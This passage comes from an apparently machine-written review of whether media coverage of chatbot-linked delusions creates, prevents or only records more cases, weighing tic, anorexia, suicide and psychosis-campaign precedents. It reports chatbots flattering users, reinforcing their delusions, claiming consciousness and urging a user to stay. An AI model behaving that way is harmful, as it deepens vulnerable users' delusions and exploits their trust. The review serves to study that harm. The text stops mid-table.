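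By January 2026, Müller-Vahl and colleagues were seeing fewer cases but feared that an American reality television show could lead to more. They attribute the decline partly to accurate public information, though the end of lockdowns could also explain it.

The videos almost certainly shaped the form of the illness and probably added to the number of cases. The pandemic also contributed, but nobody has measured how much. *Update on the Pathophysiology and Management of Tics* (2026) similarly attributes much of the rise to the pandemic and calls social media an important instigating factor.

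This is the strongest precedent for involuntary symptoms spreading through media, but there are two reasons not to apply it directly to delusions. Viewers could see and hear the tics, whereas a reader gets only a description of someone else's belief. Functional tics also respond readily to attention, and distraction reduced them in 31 of the 32 Hanover patients, but a delusion is by definition hard to shift.

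News reports may also have a weaker effect than videos made by the person with the symptoms. The closest example involving news is an outbreak of tic-like symptoms in Le Roy, New York, in 2011 and 2012, which affected 19 people, nearly all of them pupils at one high school. According to Gary and colleagues, experts thought that intense media attention may have made the symptoms worse. But these people had been in contact with one another, so the news can't have been the only way the symptoms spread.

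### Anorexia in Hong Kong after 1994

In November 1994, a schoolgirl with anorexia collapsed and died on a busy street in Hong Kong. The press covered the death heavily, and experts explained it using the Western account of anorexia, in which people starve themselves because they fear being fat. The girl may not have fitted that account. Wood From Eden's *Anorexia was the gender dysphoria of yesterday*, summarising Ethan Watters's book *Crazy Like Us*, reports that nobody had heard her say she was dieting.

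The psychiatrist Sing Lee had been studying anorexia in the city for years. In 1993, Lee, Ho and Hsu reported that 41 of 70 patients had shown no fear of fatness at any point in their illness. Many of Lee's patients complained instead of feeling bloated. *The Americanization of Mental Illness* (Watters, 2010) made the city's later experience famous as a case of a Western illness spreading through publicity. According to Watters, both the number of cases and the share of patients who feared fatness rose after the girl's death. Lee's explanation was that when the media, schools and doctors all talk about eating disorders, people in distress may take one up, consciously or not, as a way of expressing that distress.

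The published figures show a much smaller increase than the one in the story. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *Crazy Like Us* reports that within months psychiatrists were seeing "hundreds of times" as many cases. *The changing profile of eating disorders at a tertiary psychiatric clinic* (Lee, Ng and colleagues, 2010) reports that 67 patients with eating disorders came to a specialist clinic between 1987 and 1997, and 128 between 1998 and 2007, an increase from about six a year to about 13. Because the data are split at 1998, they can't show whether the numbers jumped after the death in 1994 or rose gradually.

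There is better evidence that the form of anorexia changed. Lee and colleagues found that anorexia at the clinic increasingly involved a fear of fatness, as in the Western form. But 29 of the 70 patients in the 1993 study already had that fear before the coverage, so coverage may have made the Western form more common but did not introduce it.

Better recognition probably explains some of the growth in numbers. In 1997, Leung and Lee warned in *The variable presentation and early recognition of anorexia nervosa in Hong Kong* that doctors who relied on Western criteria could miss patients without a fear of fatness. One woman interviewed for the South China Morning Post's *starved attention* had consulted doctors and herbalists for seven years without learning that anorexia existed. According to Astral Codex Ten, recognition probably doesn't explain all of the growth, because in the United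 States people with advanced anorexia tend to end up in hospital whether or not they hide it.

Hong Kong was also changing in other ways. The anthropologist Greg Downey, in Neuroanthropology's *Exporting American mental illness* (2010), points to diet products, the fitness industry, images of idealised bodies and changes in what people ate. Any of these could have made more people afraid of being fat, even without news coverage of anorexia.

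The case is therefore evidence that the illness changed form, with coverage as one of several likely causes, but it is little evidence that coverage made more people ill. A change in form can itself do harm, however. *The Intermediate-Term Outcome of Chinese Patients With Anorexia Nervosa in Hong Kong* followed 88 patients for at least four years after they fell ill, and those with a fear of fatness tended to do worse. If coverage gave that fear to people who would otherwise have had the form without it, some of them may have been ill for longer. Patients with the fear may also have differed from the others in ways unrelated to coverage.

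The Hong Kong case resembles the chatbot coverage more closely than any other precedent. In both, news stories about a previously unknown person came with expert explanations and a label that was new to many readers. The case also suggests how publicity could lead to an illness that nobody chooses, because people can choose the behaviour that leads to it. Astral Codex Ten proposes that anorexia can follow from any extreme diet that a person keeps up for long enough and comes to enjoy. Similarly, a news story might lead people to spend long nights talking to a chatbot, which might then lead to delusions.

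### The "Blue Whale" game

From 2016, news reports described an online game called "Blue Whale" that supposedly gave teenagers a series of tasks ending in suicide. They also reported alleged deaths in Russia, India and the United States. According to *Reconceptualising the Digital Gender Divide, Accommodating New Forms of Virtual Gender-Based Violence*, no evidence ever linked the game to self-harm or suicide attempts, and it may not have existed in any concrete form until the traditional media wrote about it. *Examining the Self-Harm and Suicide Contagion Effects of the Blue Whale Challenge*, a 2020 study of posts on YouTube and Twitter, also found too little evidence to conclude that the game was real. Accounts of when it started range from 2013 to 2015.

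The story could have caused harm even though it was false. Someone who read about the game could have set up a real one, or a teenager could have gone looking for it. But the story might have changed only the theme of the harm if a teenager who was already suicidal looked up the game because it was in the news, or used its name for self-harm that had begun earlier.

Showing that coverage created victims would require cases in which a young person with no history of self-harm learned of the game from the news and then took part in it. A newspaper report blaming a death on the game isn't enough. There may have been real imitators, but the evidence for them is too weak to conclude from "Blue Whale" that coverage increased the number of victims.

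The same route could be more dangerous with chatbots. A teenager who looked for "Blue Whale" had to find an organiser, who may not have existed, whereas a reader who wonders whether they can "awaken" a chatbot can try it within a minute, sometimes with a persona that another user has posted. The chatbot may play along.

### Mass killings

Research on mass killings tests for contagion more directly, by asking whether attacks cluster in time. In *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings*, Towers and colleagues (2015) fitted a model in which each attack raises the chance of another for a while. In simplified form:

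attacks expected on day *t* = baseline + the sum, over all earlier attacks, of (*n* / *d*) × *e*^(−days since that attack / *d*)

Towers and colleagues estimated that each US mass killing with a firearm set off an average of at least 0.30 further attacks, with an average delay of 13 days. If their model is right, about 30% of these attacks would not have happened without an earlier one. The researchers found no such effect for shootings that killed fewer people, which usually get less national coverage. They took this as a sign that news coverage might be responsible, but they did not measure coverage.

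Chance produces clusters too. Mass killings with firearms occurred about once every two weeks in the United States in the period studied. If they had occurred at random, about 60% would still have been followed by another within 13 days (1 − *e*^(−13/14)). Researchers disagree about whether the real clusters were tighter than that. Adam Lankford and Sara Tomek (2018) examined mass killings from the same years and found no significant evidence of short-term contagion. James Alan Fox and colleagues (2021), who did measure news coverage, found that mass shootings led to more coverage, but that coverage had little effect on the number of shootings soon afterwards.

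A short-term rise in the number of attacks is therefore unproven. These studies would miss slower imitation, in which an attacker copies the style of a case from years earlier. Such imitation would change the form of the violence if the attacker would have been violent anyway, and increase the number of attacks if not.

Because a mass killing is a deliberate act, this research is more relevant to violence or suicide after chatbot use than to delusions. It also shows how hard it would be to detect contagion in the chatbot cases from their timing. Researchers still disagree about whether mass killings are contagious even though the dates are known, and the onset of a delusion is often uncertain by weeks or months.

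### How delusions take up new themes

People's delusions drew on the culture around them long before chatbots existed. Tong, Gong and Yao note in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2026) that websites, satellites and messaging apps have all appeared in delusions since the spread of the internet.

The "Truman Show" delusion is a well-known example from the media. In the 1998 film *The Truman Show*, a man discovers that his whole life is a television programme and that everyone he knows is an actor. The psychiatrist Joel Gold and the philosopher Ian Gold later described patients who believed that they too were the unwitting stars of such a programme, and some of them named the film.

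The film, or the reality television that followed it, may have made some people ill, but nobody has shown that psychosis became more common as a result. The belief that other people are watching and are part of a plot is much older than television. The simpler explanation is that the film changed the theme of delusions in people who were becoming ill anyway, because it described precisely how the world had started to feel to them.

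Much of what people report in the chatbot cases fits the same explanation. Grandiosity and persecution, both common in the reports that Morrin and colleagues studied, are among the oldest themes in psychiatry. A few patients with no recorded chatbot use also have delusions about AI, so they may have taken the theme from the news or conversation.

But Tong and colleagues say AI might do more than supply the theme of a delusion. In someone with schizophrenia or a mood disorder, it may do only that. In someone vulnerable, stress related to AI might bring on a psychosis that would not have happened otherwise. A sycophantic chatbot might also strengthen an exaggerated belief that never becomes a full psychosis. The last two possibilities could mean more people in trouble, but Tong and colleagues say the existing reports aren't enough to reliably distinguish the three.

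Comparisons with film and television also leave out the most important difference, which is that a chatbot can reply. A man who thinks that a chatbot has chosen him can ask it whether he is right, and it may agree, whereas a man who thinks that his life is a television programme can't ask the programme. A change in the theme of a delusion could then make the illness more severe.

### Which effects would be harmful in the chatbot case

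Coverage would clearly do harm if it increased the number of people who fall ill. To do that, it would have to change what some people do, since reading about a delusion is very unlikely to cause one in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. The most likely change is in how people use chatbots. They might talk to chatbots for longer, or try to find out whether the chatbots are conscious. The tic-like behaviours show that media can add cases of an illness that nobody chooses, and the Hong Kong evidence suggests that a deliberate behaviour could be the link between coverage and illness, but neither shows that this has happened with delusions.

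If coverage changed which illness a person developed, it would do harm if the new illness were worse than the one it replaced. Someone who develops a delusion instead of depression may lose their job or their marriage before accepting that anything is wrong. But a delusion could conceivably get a person into treatment sooner than a less noticeable depression would. So far there is no good evidence that coverage of chatbot cases has changed which illnesses people develop.

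A change in theme is by far the best supported of the three, and is usually harmless in itself. A patient who fears a chatbot is not necessarily worse off than one who fears the secret police. The change would become harmful if it led the patient to rely more on a chatbot that agrees with the delusion, or if it misled the people trying to help. For example, doctors had mistaken the Hanover patients' symptoms for ordinary tics, so 20 of the 32 had taken tic medication, which rarely helps with functional tics. Similarly, a family that sees a first episode of schizophrenia as a problem with ChatGPT may delete the app and wait instead of seeking treatment.

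Researchers could look for an increase in cases by tracking how people use chatbots after a prominent story. If vulnerable readers spend more hours on them or start asking whether chatbots are conscious, coverage could be leading to new cases by the most plausible route. If those readers use chatbots less, the story may be preventing cases.

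## The case that coverage protects people

Each chatbot user sees only their own conversations. A man who believes that ChatGPT has chosen him for a mission can't see that it has told other people the same thing. His family may not know what is happening, and the company, which could find the pattern in its records, has little reason to publish it. News stories let users and families compare their experiences with other people's, and they pressure the company to fix the product.

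### Stories of coping

The best evidence that a story can help its readers comes from suicide research. Niederkrotenthaler, Voracek and colleagues (2010), in *Role of media reports in completed and prevented suicide*, named this protective effect the Papageno effect, after a character in Mozart's opera *The Magic Flute*. Papageno fears that he has lost the woman he loves and is about to kill himself when three boys remind him that he has other ways to cope.

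Researchers collected 497 articles about suicide from Austria's 11 largest newspapers in the first half of 2005. For each article, they compared the suicide rate in the newspaper's main market in the week from publication with the rate two weeks earlier. Suicides tended to fall after articles about people who had coped with a crisis without harming themselves. They tended to rise after repeated stories about the same death and after articles built around expert opinion or statistics. Reporting guidelines recommended nine features as protective, including a helpline number, but only one of them, a focus on suicidal thoughts without a suicidal act, was associated with a fall.

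These associations are weak. The correlation for repeated reporting was 0.12, which means it accounts for about 1.4% of the variation in suicide rates. The researchers also tested around 40 features, so a few would probably have looked significant by chance.

A later study in Toronto had far more articles. Hawley, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues (2022), in *Is the narrative the message?*, sorted 6,367 of them from 2011 to 2014 and followed the city's suicides for four weeks after each one:

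| Kind of article | Number | Suicides over the next four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful: a celebrity's suicide, or another person's suicide with the method | 2,882 | Rose or levelled off |
| Protective: hope, coping or sources of help, with no suicide or attempt | 355 | Fell |
| All others | 3,130 | Changed little |

This pattern is consistent with the type of story mattering, but the number of articles makes the evidence look stronger than it is. About 30 articles appeared in an average week, and the analysis pairs all of them with the same deaths, so the real sample is closer to 200 weeks than to 6,367 articles. An average week had about 14 harmful articles and fewer than two protective ones, so it is hard to attribute a fall in suicides to the protective ones. The differences were also largest in the fourth week, when most researchers would expect an effect to be fading. Hawley and colleagues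 acknowledge that this could be chance.

A 2017 song by the American rapper Logic provided a test with a much larger audience. Its title is the phone number of the national crisis line, and it is about a conversation between a suicidal caller and a counsellor. Niederkrotenthaler, Tran and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Logic’s hip hop song … with Lifeline calls and suicides*, studied the 34 days when public attention to the song was greatest, after its release and after Logic performed it at two televised awards ceremonies. The crisis line received 9,915 more calls than their time series model predicted, or 6.9% more. There were 245 fewer suicides than predicted, or 5.5% fewer (95% confidence interval 0.8% to 10.1%).

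Suicides would probably not have fallen if the song had mainly caused distress. More calls could still mean more distress, and Shaman and colleagues used calls to the same line as a measure of suicidal thoughts. The confidence interval for the drop in suicides also only narrowly excludes no effect, and something else could have lowered the numbers in those few weeks. The song was also a hit that gave listeners a number to call, so an ordinary article about recovery would probably do much less.

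Randomised trials are better at ruling out coincidence, because the researchers decide who sees the story. *Effects of suicide prevention videos developed by and targeting adolescents* tested a short film in which a teenager describes having suicidal thoughts, getting help and recovering. Adolescents who watched it reported fewer suicidal thoughts, and they were still more willing to seek help four weeks later. *Experiences of suicide survivors of sharing their stories about suicidality* cites a meta-analysis of trials in which people vulnerable to suicidal thoughts or behaviour benefited most. Personal stories of recovery also had clearer benefits than other prevention messages.

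That result matters because a harmful story is most likely to hurt vulnerable readers. But the trials measure suicidal thoughts rather than deaths, because a trial would have to be enormous to detect a change in deaths. According to *Effects of media stories featuring coping with suicidal crises on psychiatric patients*, the earlier trials also recruited from the general population or online, so they provide less evidence about people who are already ill.

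Taken together, the trials indicate that a small, short-term reduction in suicidal thoughts is likely. The population studies suggest that this can sometimes prevent deaths, but their evidence is much weaker than the evidence that celebrity suicides lead to more deaths.

### How much of the coverage is protective

Such stories are rare, making up 6% of the Toronto articles. One young man interviewed for *Young adult perspectives on media content related to suicide in South India* said he had not seen "even a small paragraph" in the newspapers about someone overcoming suicidal thoughts. Coverage of chatbots is unlikely to include a larger share of these stories, because lawsuits over deaths prompt so much of it. An article about the sixteen-year-old's death could list a helpline and quote a psychiatrist and still not count as protective by the Toronto definition.

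Defenders of coverage can reply that editors are free to change this. In Toronto, the number of protective articles rose from 54 in 2011 to 130 in 2014. Stories about delusions also have an advantage, since the person at the centre is usually alive and can describe getting better. In Reboot's *Surviving AI Psychosis*, for example, Anthony Tan describes his own breakdown in December 2024. But this reply defends coverage that editors could publish, and most of the suicide coverage that readers see is not protective.

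### People who left a delusion after a news story

The best-known person to recover is Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto. In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced him that they had invented mathematics that could break encryption. Brooks later told his story to The New York Times to warn others.

One reader of the article was James, a man in upstate New York who thought ChatGPT was alive and had spent $900 on a computer system to free it from OpenAI. In Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), he describes getting a few paragraphs in and thinking, "Oh my God, this is what happened to me". He sent the article to friends and joined the support group it mentioned, which the Human Line Project runs.

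Chad Nicholls, a software engineer in Ohio, had spent six months on a project to teach AI models empathy. Harrison Dupré's *Meet the Group Breaking People Out of AI Delusions* reports that Nicholls saw Brooks on CNN and contacted him. ChatGPT had told Nicholls that he was "uniquely qualified" to make his discoveries. Seeing that it had told Brooks much the same thing undermined the claim, because praise that a chatbot gives many people is poor evidence for any one person's theory. A general warning that chatbots flatter their users might not have had the same effect.

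These accounts are detailed and believable, but there are only two of them. Both men were reacting to the same person's story, both later became moderators of the group, and the group puts journalists in touch with members who want to talk. The moderators say that press stories have made other users doubt their delusions too, but they don't say how many. They also have a stake in whether coverage helps, since the group campaigns on the issue and Brooks works for it and is suing OpenAI.

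James and Nicholls might have recovered without the coverage. Nicholls was already puzzled that the product he was building failed whenever he tested it, according to CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*. Other delusions ended without a news story. Brooks began to doubt when the authorities he had alerted didn't respond, and gave up the belief after Google's chatbot Gemini told him the claims were impossible. Micky Small, a writer in Los Angeles, stopped believing ChatGPT when the soulmate it had promised didn't appear at a bookshop.

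The largest collection of cases can't show how common such recoveries are. Morrin and colleagues found a mention of recovery in only 8 of their 185 reports, and the form for relatives had no question about what ended the episode. People who recovered quickly after reading an article may never have contacted a support group, so the true number could be much higher than two.

Documented cases of relatives stepping in because of a story are even harder to find. Harrison Dupré describes a mother who texted a moderator through the nights when her son was in crisis, but she had flown out to him because she had heard about his delusions. In March 2026, 404 Media published an article on how friends and families can recognise and approach someone in this state. That kind of coverage could help when the person affected doesn't recognise that they are unwell, but nobody has measured whether it does.

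### When a warning fails

Brooks told Harrison Dupré that for every email he gets from someone like Nicholls, he gets another from a user who insists that Brooks was never deluded and had been onto something. These readers used a story meant as a warning to support their own beliefs. The even split describes only people who wrote to him, and most readers with a delusion probably did not.

The group has had the most success with people who already have doubts. It also finds scientific delusions easier to shift than spiritual ones, because someone can check the mathematics. Only 16 of the 102 delusions that Morrin and colleagues identified involved scientific or pseudoscientific discoveries. The most common belief, that the AI was conscious, is much harder to disprove.

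A warning may also not be enough to protect people who understand it. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) mathematically models a user who weighs every reply perfectly rationally. Even if this user knows the chatbot may be sycophantic, they can become confident in a false belief because they can't tell which replies are flattery. Real people can protect themselves more simply by ending their conversations with the chatbot, and a news story may be more useful for prompting them to do that than for teaching them to read the replies more carefully.

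A warning can be dangerous even when it works. Brooks became suicidal and deeply ashamed after realising that none of it was real. James and Nicholls had a group of people to turn to as soon as they recognised their own state, but someone who recognises theirs by reading a mocking story that doesn't mention help would not have that support.

Warnings are still useful, and they probably help most at an early stage, when people are still open to doubting a belief. These people are also the least likely to appear in any collection of cases, because a user who reads about Brooks and closes a strange conversation after an hour has no story to tell a journalist.

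### Do public warnings bring earlier treatment?

Campaigns about psychosis offer the closest test of whether publicity gets people help sooner, and the results are mixed. Earlier treatment is associated with milder symptoms and better functioning, sometimes decades later. *Psychosis Mental Health Campaigns* (Straub, Pemberton and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 campaigns that taught the public, teachers or doctors to recognise the early signs. Twelve measured how long people had been psychotic before they got treatment. This delay shortened in four campaigns and did not change in six. In the other two, the overall delay stayed the same, but some patients got treatment sooner or some stages of the process became quicker.

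The best-known success is a Norwegian programme called TIPS, which ran a campaign, stopped it and started it again. *Early intervention in schizophrenia* reports that the delay fell from 16 weeks to 5 and that the gain disappeared when the campaign stopped. The longer record in Straub and colleagues is less tidy:

| Period | Campaign running? | Median delay before treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first campaign | No | 26 weeks |
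| 1997–1998 | Yes | 6 weeks |
| 1999–2000 | Yes | 14 weeks |
| Between campaigns | No | 15 weeks |
| Campaign resumed | Yes | 14 weeks |
| 2007–2008 | Yes | 25 weeks |
| 2008–2010 | Yes | 8 weeks |

The two shortest delays came while a campaign was running, but so did one of the longest. Publicity seems able to shorten the delay, but not reliably.

News coverage of chatbot cases is at a disadvantage to these campaigns, which lasted about three years on average and usually told people where to get help. But it describes behaviour that relatives can observe, such as talking to a chatbot until two in the morning, while early psychosis in general is easy to mistake for ordinary teenage moodiness or stress. Only a third of the carefully planned campaigns worked, so scattered news stories are unlikely to have a large and consistent effect.

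### Pressure on companies

Changes to the product could protect far more people than warnings do. OpenAI estimated that about 560,000 ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a week. If that is right, a safer model that helped 1% of them would help 5,600 people. But it is hard to tell which changes the coverage caused.

OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025, before the earliest known news story about ChatGPT and psychosis appeared in May, so such coverage did not cause the first important fix. The company said in May that it had failed to catch the problem before launch.

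OpenAI's next main model, GPT-5, came out in August 2025. Sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to under 6%, according to OpenAI figures reported by CBS News. In an outside audit, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), research assistants noted that GPT-4o claimed to be conscious and asked a user to stay, while GPT-5 calmed a user's delusional ideas. In another conversation, though, GPT-5 redirected the user and reinforced the delusion in the same sentence.

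Newspapers had been running long accounts of delusions since June, so this coverage could have influenced GPT-5. But OpenAI had known about the sycophancy since April, and a new model takes months to build. Coverage may have made fixing the sycophancy more urgent, but OpenAI had reason to fix it anyway.

The link is stronger for parental controls. OpenAI announced them in early September 2025, a week after the sixteen-year-old's parents sued, and released them later that month. The company had probably started work on them before the lawsuit, since few companies could design such a feature in a few weeks, but the lawsuit very likely affected when they appeared.

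A lawsuit puts pressure on a company even if no newspaper reports it, so coverage doesn't deserve all the credit. But lawsuits and coverage are hard to separate because each leads to more of the other. The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* describes how the Human Line Project's founder, Etienne Brisson, teamed up with a legal organisation that later filed a group of lawsuits against OpenAI, including one for Brooks. Brooks had told his story to the press months before the lawsuits, which then became news themselves.

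Coverage may also have helped make information public. In October 2025, after months of reporting and the first lawsuits, OpenAI published its estimate of how many users showed signs of psychosis or mania. Only OpenAI could have produced that estimate, and without public attention the company would have had little reason to release it.

The pressure has not solved the problem. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested newer models on conversation histories from 18 people who had reported delusional spirals, and found that the models still showed behaviours typical of those spirals.

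### What silence would have cost

Others noticed the problem before journalists did. Brisson began looking for cases on Reddit in spring 2025, after a relative who believed ChatGPT was sentient ended up in hospital. In the first week he wrote to about 25 people, and the ten or so who replied told him of six deaths or hospital admissions. But a Reddit thread reaches few doctors or regulators, and most affected families would never have seen it.

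The case Pierre and colleagues described was apparently the first published clinical report of new-onset psychosis linked to a chatbot, and it came out about six months after the first news story. Morrin and colleagues studied the Human Line reports because no surveillance data existed. In the meantime, families had nowhere to turn. "Nobody knows who knows what to do," said a woman whose husband had developed messianic delusions, in a June 2025 Futurism report relayed by Slashdot's *People Are Being Committed After Spiraling Into 'ChatGPT Psychosis'*.

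Coverage has also helped researchers test chatbots. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) built simulated users from 40 sources on real cases, many of them news reports, to test how safely chatbots respond. Without coverage, such tests would probably have come later and been less realistic.

Silence in 2025 would therefore have left users and relatives thinking that they were alone, and the best evidence would have stayed with the companies. Leaving out one more story does much less harm now that doctors, regulators and many users know the pattern. The tenth detailed account of a death adds little as a warning, though it may be just as risky for a vulnerable reader as the first. A story about a new kind of failure, or about a product that people still believe to be safe, would again be very useful.

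## Does coverage produce more cases or more recorded cases?

On the third view, coverage changes how many cases are recorded, while about as many people fall ill as before. A patient who has read about "AI psychosis" is more likely to mention ChatGPT to a psychiatrist, and a psychiatrist who has read about it is more likely to ask about chatbot use. A family may also say "AI psychosis" to describe an obsession with a chatbot that they would once have just called odd.

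Knowledge of these cases has depended on publicity from the start. Au Yeung and colleagues note that it comes largely from media stories and doctors' reports on single patients. Journalists and doctors both tend to choose striking cases, so their accounts can't show how common the problem is.

Torous told the Harvard Gazette that what psychiatrists see in emergency departments and clinics "seems very different" from what the press describes. He thinks this is partly because people now apply the label to any case involving AI, which obscures the stories of people a chatbot may really have made ill. Press accounts may also leave out medical details such as a family history of schizophrenia.

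Other clinicians have seen more cases than Torous. In January 2026, The New York Times published the experiences of more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists. More than 30 of them described emergencies such as psychosis or suicidal thoughts, according to *Psychiatrists Increasingly Navigating How To Treat Problems Caused By AI Chatbots*, a summary of the article. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (2026) mentions a forensic psychiatrist in Sacramento who counted two cases among about 30 people evaluated in a year. But clinicians with a case to describe were probably more eager to talk to a reporter, and people who need a forensic evaluation are not typical patients.

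### How better recording can look like contagion

If publicity makes doctors twice as likely to record a case, the number of recorded cases doubles even if no more people become ill. A much smaller increase in recording could also mislead researchers.

Suppose 200 people in a region develop chatbot-associated delusions each year, and doctors record the chatbot's role in 15% of these cases, or 30. If coverage increased cases by 13%, which is the average rise found in suicides after a celebrity's suicide, doctors would record about 34. They would also record 34 if the number of cases stayed at 200 but they recorded the chatbot's role in 17% of them. The second increase would reflect ascertainment bias, an error that arises when the chance of being counted differs between the periods or groups that researchers compare.

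Clinicians have probably become more likely to ask patients about their AI use. Carroll's *Therapists Should Ask Patients About Their AI Use, New Paper Advises* reports on a 2026 article in JAMA Psychiatry that recommended asking. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a case report from June 2026, gives similar advice, and *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI*, from September, offers clinicians a structured way to ask. If clinicians follow this advice, recorded cases will increase even if the illness becomes no more common.

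Whether a form asks about something can greatly affect how often people report it. Among the reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed, 52 of the 95 that people wrote about themselves mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis. Only 8 of the 90 written by relatives and others did, and their version of the form didn't ask about it. Some relatives may not have known of a diagnosis, but the missing question probably explains much of the gap.

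### Does publicity change what people call illness?

In 2023, the psychologists Lucy Foulkes and Jack Andrews proposed that awareness campaigns might be contributing to the rise in reported mental health problems, an idea they called the prevalence inflation hypothesis. Campaigns help some people recognise an illness they had overlooked, but may lead others to see ordinary distress as a disorder. Both changes can add reports without making anyone ill. But a person who decides that their nerves are an anxiety disorder may start avoiding whatever makes them nervous and become more anxious as a result, so the hypothesis allows for more illness as well as more reports.

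Experiments better support the claim that awareness efforts change how people label their experiences than the claim that they make people ill. *The psychological consequences of mental health awareness efforts*, by Foulkes, Winterburn and colleagues, reviews 11 experiments. In one, 654 people saw a social media post that presented anxiety as either common or rare. Those who saw the "common" version were more likely to think they might have an anxiety disorder, but they reported no more anxiety than the others. In another, 293 people read either a broad or a narrow definition of trauma and then watched a violent film clip. Those who read the broad definition were more likely to call watching the clip a trauma, but the two groups' symptoms did not differ.

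In *Inform and do no harm*, a randomised trial with a longer follow-up, Sandra, Segal and colleagues (2025) assigned 215 healthy young adults to a workshop on attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), the same workshop with a lesson on how expectations can create symptoms, or a workshop on sleep. A week later, people from the ordinary ADHD workshop still agreed more strongly than the sleep group that they had ADHD, but their symptoms had not changed. The added lesson halved the effect on belief at first and had eliminated it by the end of the week. Sandra and colleagues call these self-diagnoses false, but a few may have been correct, because they admitted anyone who scored below 18 on a screening test on which 14 already indicates some risk.

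Expectations can sometimes change symptoms too. Foulkes and colleagues describe a study in which researchers secretly raised some of the participants' scores on a symptom questionnaire and asked them to explain the answers. A week later, the participants reported more of those symptoms. In other experiments, people who learned about "wind turbine syndrome" felt worse while listening to wind farm sounds than people who had heard a biological explanation. But people who read a news story about a stranger's delusion aren't told that they have symptoms, so the story's effect may be closer to that of the anxiety post.

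Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed:

- **Labels in Australia:** Reavley, Jorm and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the diagnostic expansion hypothesis with a population-based survey*, asked 6,142 Australians what was wrong with a fictional person. When the person had some depressive symptoms but too few for a diagnosis, 47.7% called it depression. Those who used the label were more likely to say they would seek professional help in that situation, but were not more distressed themselves. The survey didn't test whether publicity had taught them the label.
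- **Symptoms in Norway:** Nilsen, Stormark and colleagues (2024), in *Time trends in adolescent depressive symptoms from 2010 to 2019 in Norway*, analysed 560,712 survey responses from teenagers. They checked whether teenagers with the same underlying level of depression answered six questions in the same way in different years. Almost always they did, so a change in how teenagers reported symptoms could not explain the rise in depression scores. This method would miss a change that affected all six answers equally.
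- **Symptoms across generations:** *Generational Shifts in Adolescent Mental Health* points the other way. Its tests suggested that measures of depression and social anxiety might not be equivalent for teenagers of different generations, although this may not matter much for comparing them.
- **Visits in Canada:** Foulkes and colleagues cite a study of monthly mental health visits by people aged 10 to 24 in Ontario. Visits rose in the two months after a national awareness campaign spread on Twitter in February 2012. More young people sought care, but that doesn't mean more were ill.

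More labelling isn't necessarily a mistake. Nearly a third of the Australians who read about a person with major depression didn't call it depression. Sayal and Hiller (2025), in *Debate*, argue that health services fail to recognise many young people's conditions. *Managing the consequences of rising mental‐health awareness* acknowledges that extra demand could bring in more people without a disorder and crowd out those who have one, but says this depends on how clinicians respond.

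For chatbot cases, labelling probably inflates some counts much more than others. "AI psychosis" is a broad label, so a support group or newspaper that uses it loosely can collect many cases that involve no delusion. A hospital study that requires a diagnosis of psychosis is less prone to this error. The label also spreads differently from one like ADHD, because people with a firm delusion seldom diagnose themselves. Relatives and doctors usually apply the label, so the coverage they read matters more than what the patient reads.

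### What the available figures count

The most careful count so far comes from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care, covering December 2022 to mid-April 2026. They looked for words related to AI, kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, and read the notes to see what part AI had played. This left 73 patients:

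- 28 had used a chatbot in a way that worsened their psychosis, which the researchers classed as AI psychosis. That is 0.013% of all the patients, or about one in 7,700.
- 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use.
- 17 had used a chatbot for something harmless, such as finding recipes.

At that rate, a psychiatrist with 500 patients would have had only about a 6% chance of seeing a case of AI psychosis in more than three years, so Torous could easily have seen none even if the press reports were accurate. The researchers classed the chatbot as amplifying existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases and setting off new ones in only 3, which also fits his view that chatbots rarely cause psychosis in healthy people.

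Staff recorded 24 of the 28 cases after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. That is about one a month, compared with one every four months before. GPT-4o's sycophancy could explain the increase, but chatbot use and doctors' awareness were growing too. The first news story about ChatGPT and psychosis came a year after the release, so comparing cases before and after May 2024 provides little evidence about the effect of coverage.

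Seventeen of the 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode, a much larger share than in the other two groups. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people are especially vulnerable to chatbots early in the illness. Another possible explanation is that doctors take a fuller history from a new patient and so are more likely to hear about the chatbot.

The 28 patients with delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use are just as hard to interpret. Some may have picked up the theme from the news, while others may have used chatbots but never been asked about it. If all 28 had used one and it had made them worse, the number of cases would double to 56. Bergson and colleagues list ascertainment bias among the study's limitations.

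Researchers searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in one region of Denmark. PsyPost's *AI and mental health* reports that the search included misspellings such as "ChatGBT" and found 181 notes on 126 patients. In 38 patients, chatbot use seemed to have had harmful consequences, most often worsened delusions (11 patients). Such notes became more common over time. Østergaard, who led the research, says in Aarhus University's *New research* that greater awareness among staff probably explains part of the increase. He also calls the known cases "the tip of the iceberg". Doctors may be recording more cases than they used to and still missing most of them.

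OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania is based on the largest population and the loosest definition of a case. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which reports the estimate, also puts the share of messages with such signs at 0.01%. OpenAI warns that its system produces false positives, and because these signs are so rare, even a low false-positive rate could greatly inflate the estimate. If only 0.01% of users had these signs and the system wrongly flagged another 0.06%, the estimate would still be 0.07%, but six of every seven flags would be wrong. The system could also miss people who hide their symptoms.

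The 185 reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed don't provide a rate, because the 55% with delusions is a share of the people who reported harm. The researchers started with 237 responses to the form and removed duplicates and those with too little detail.

| Source | Who could be counted | What counted as a case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
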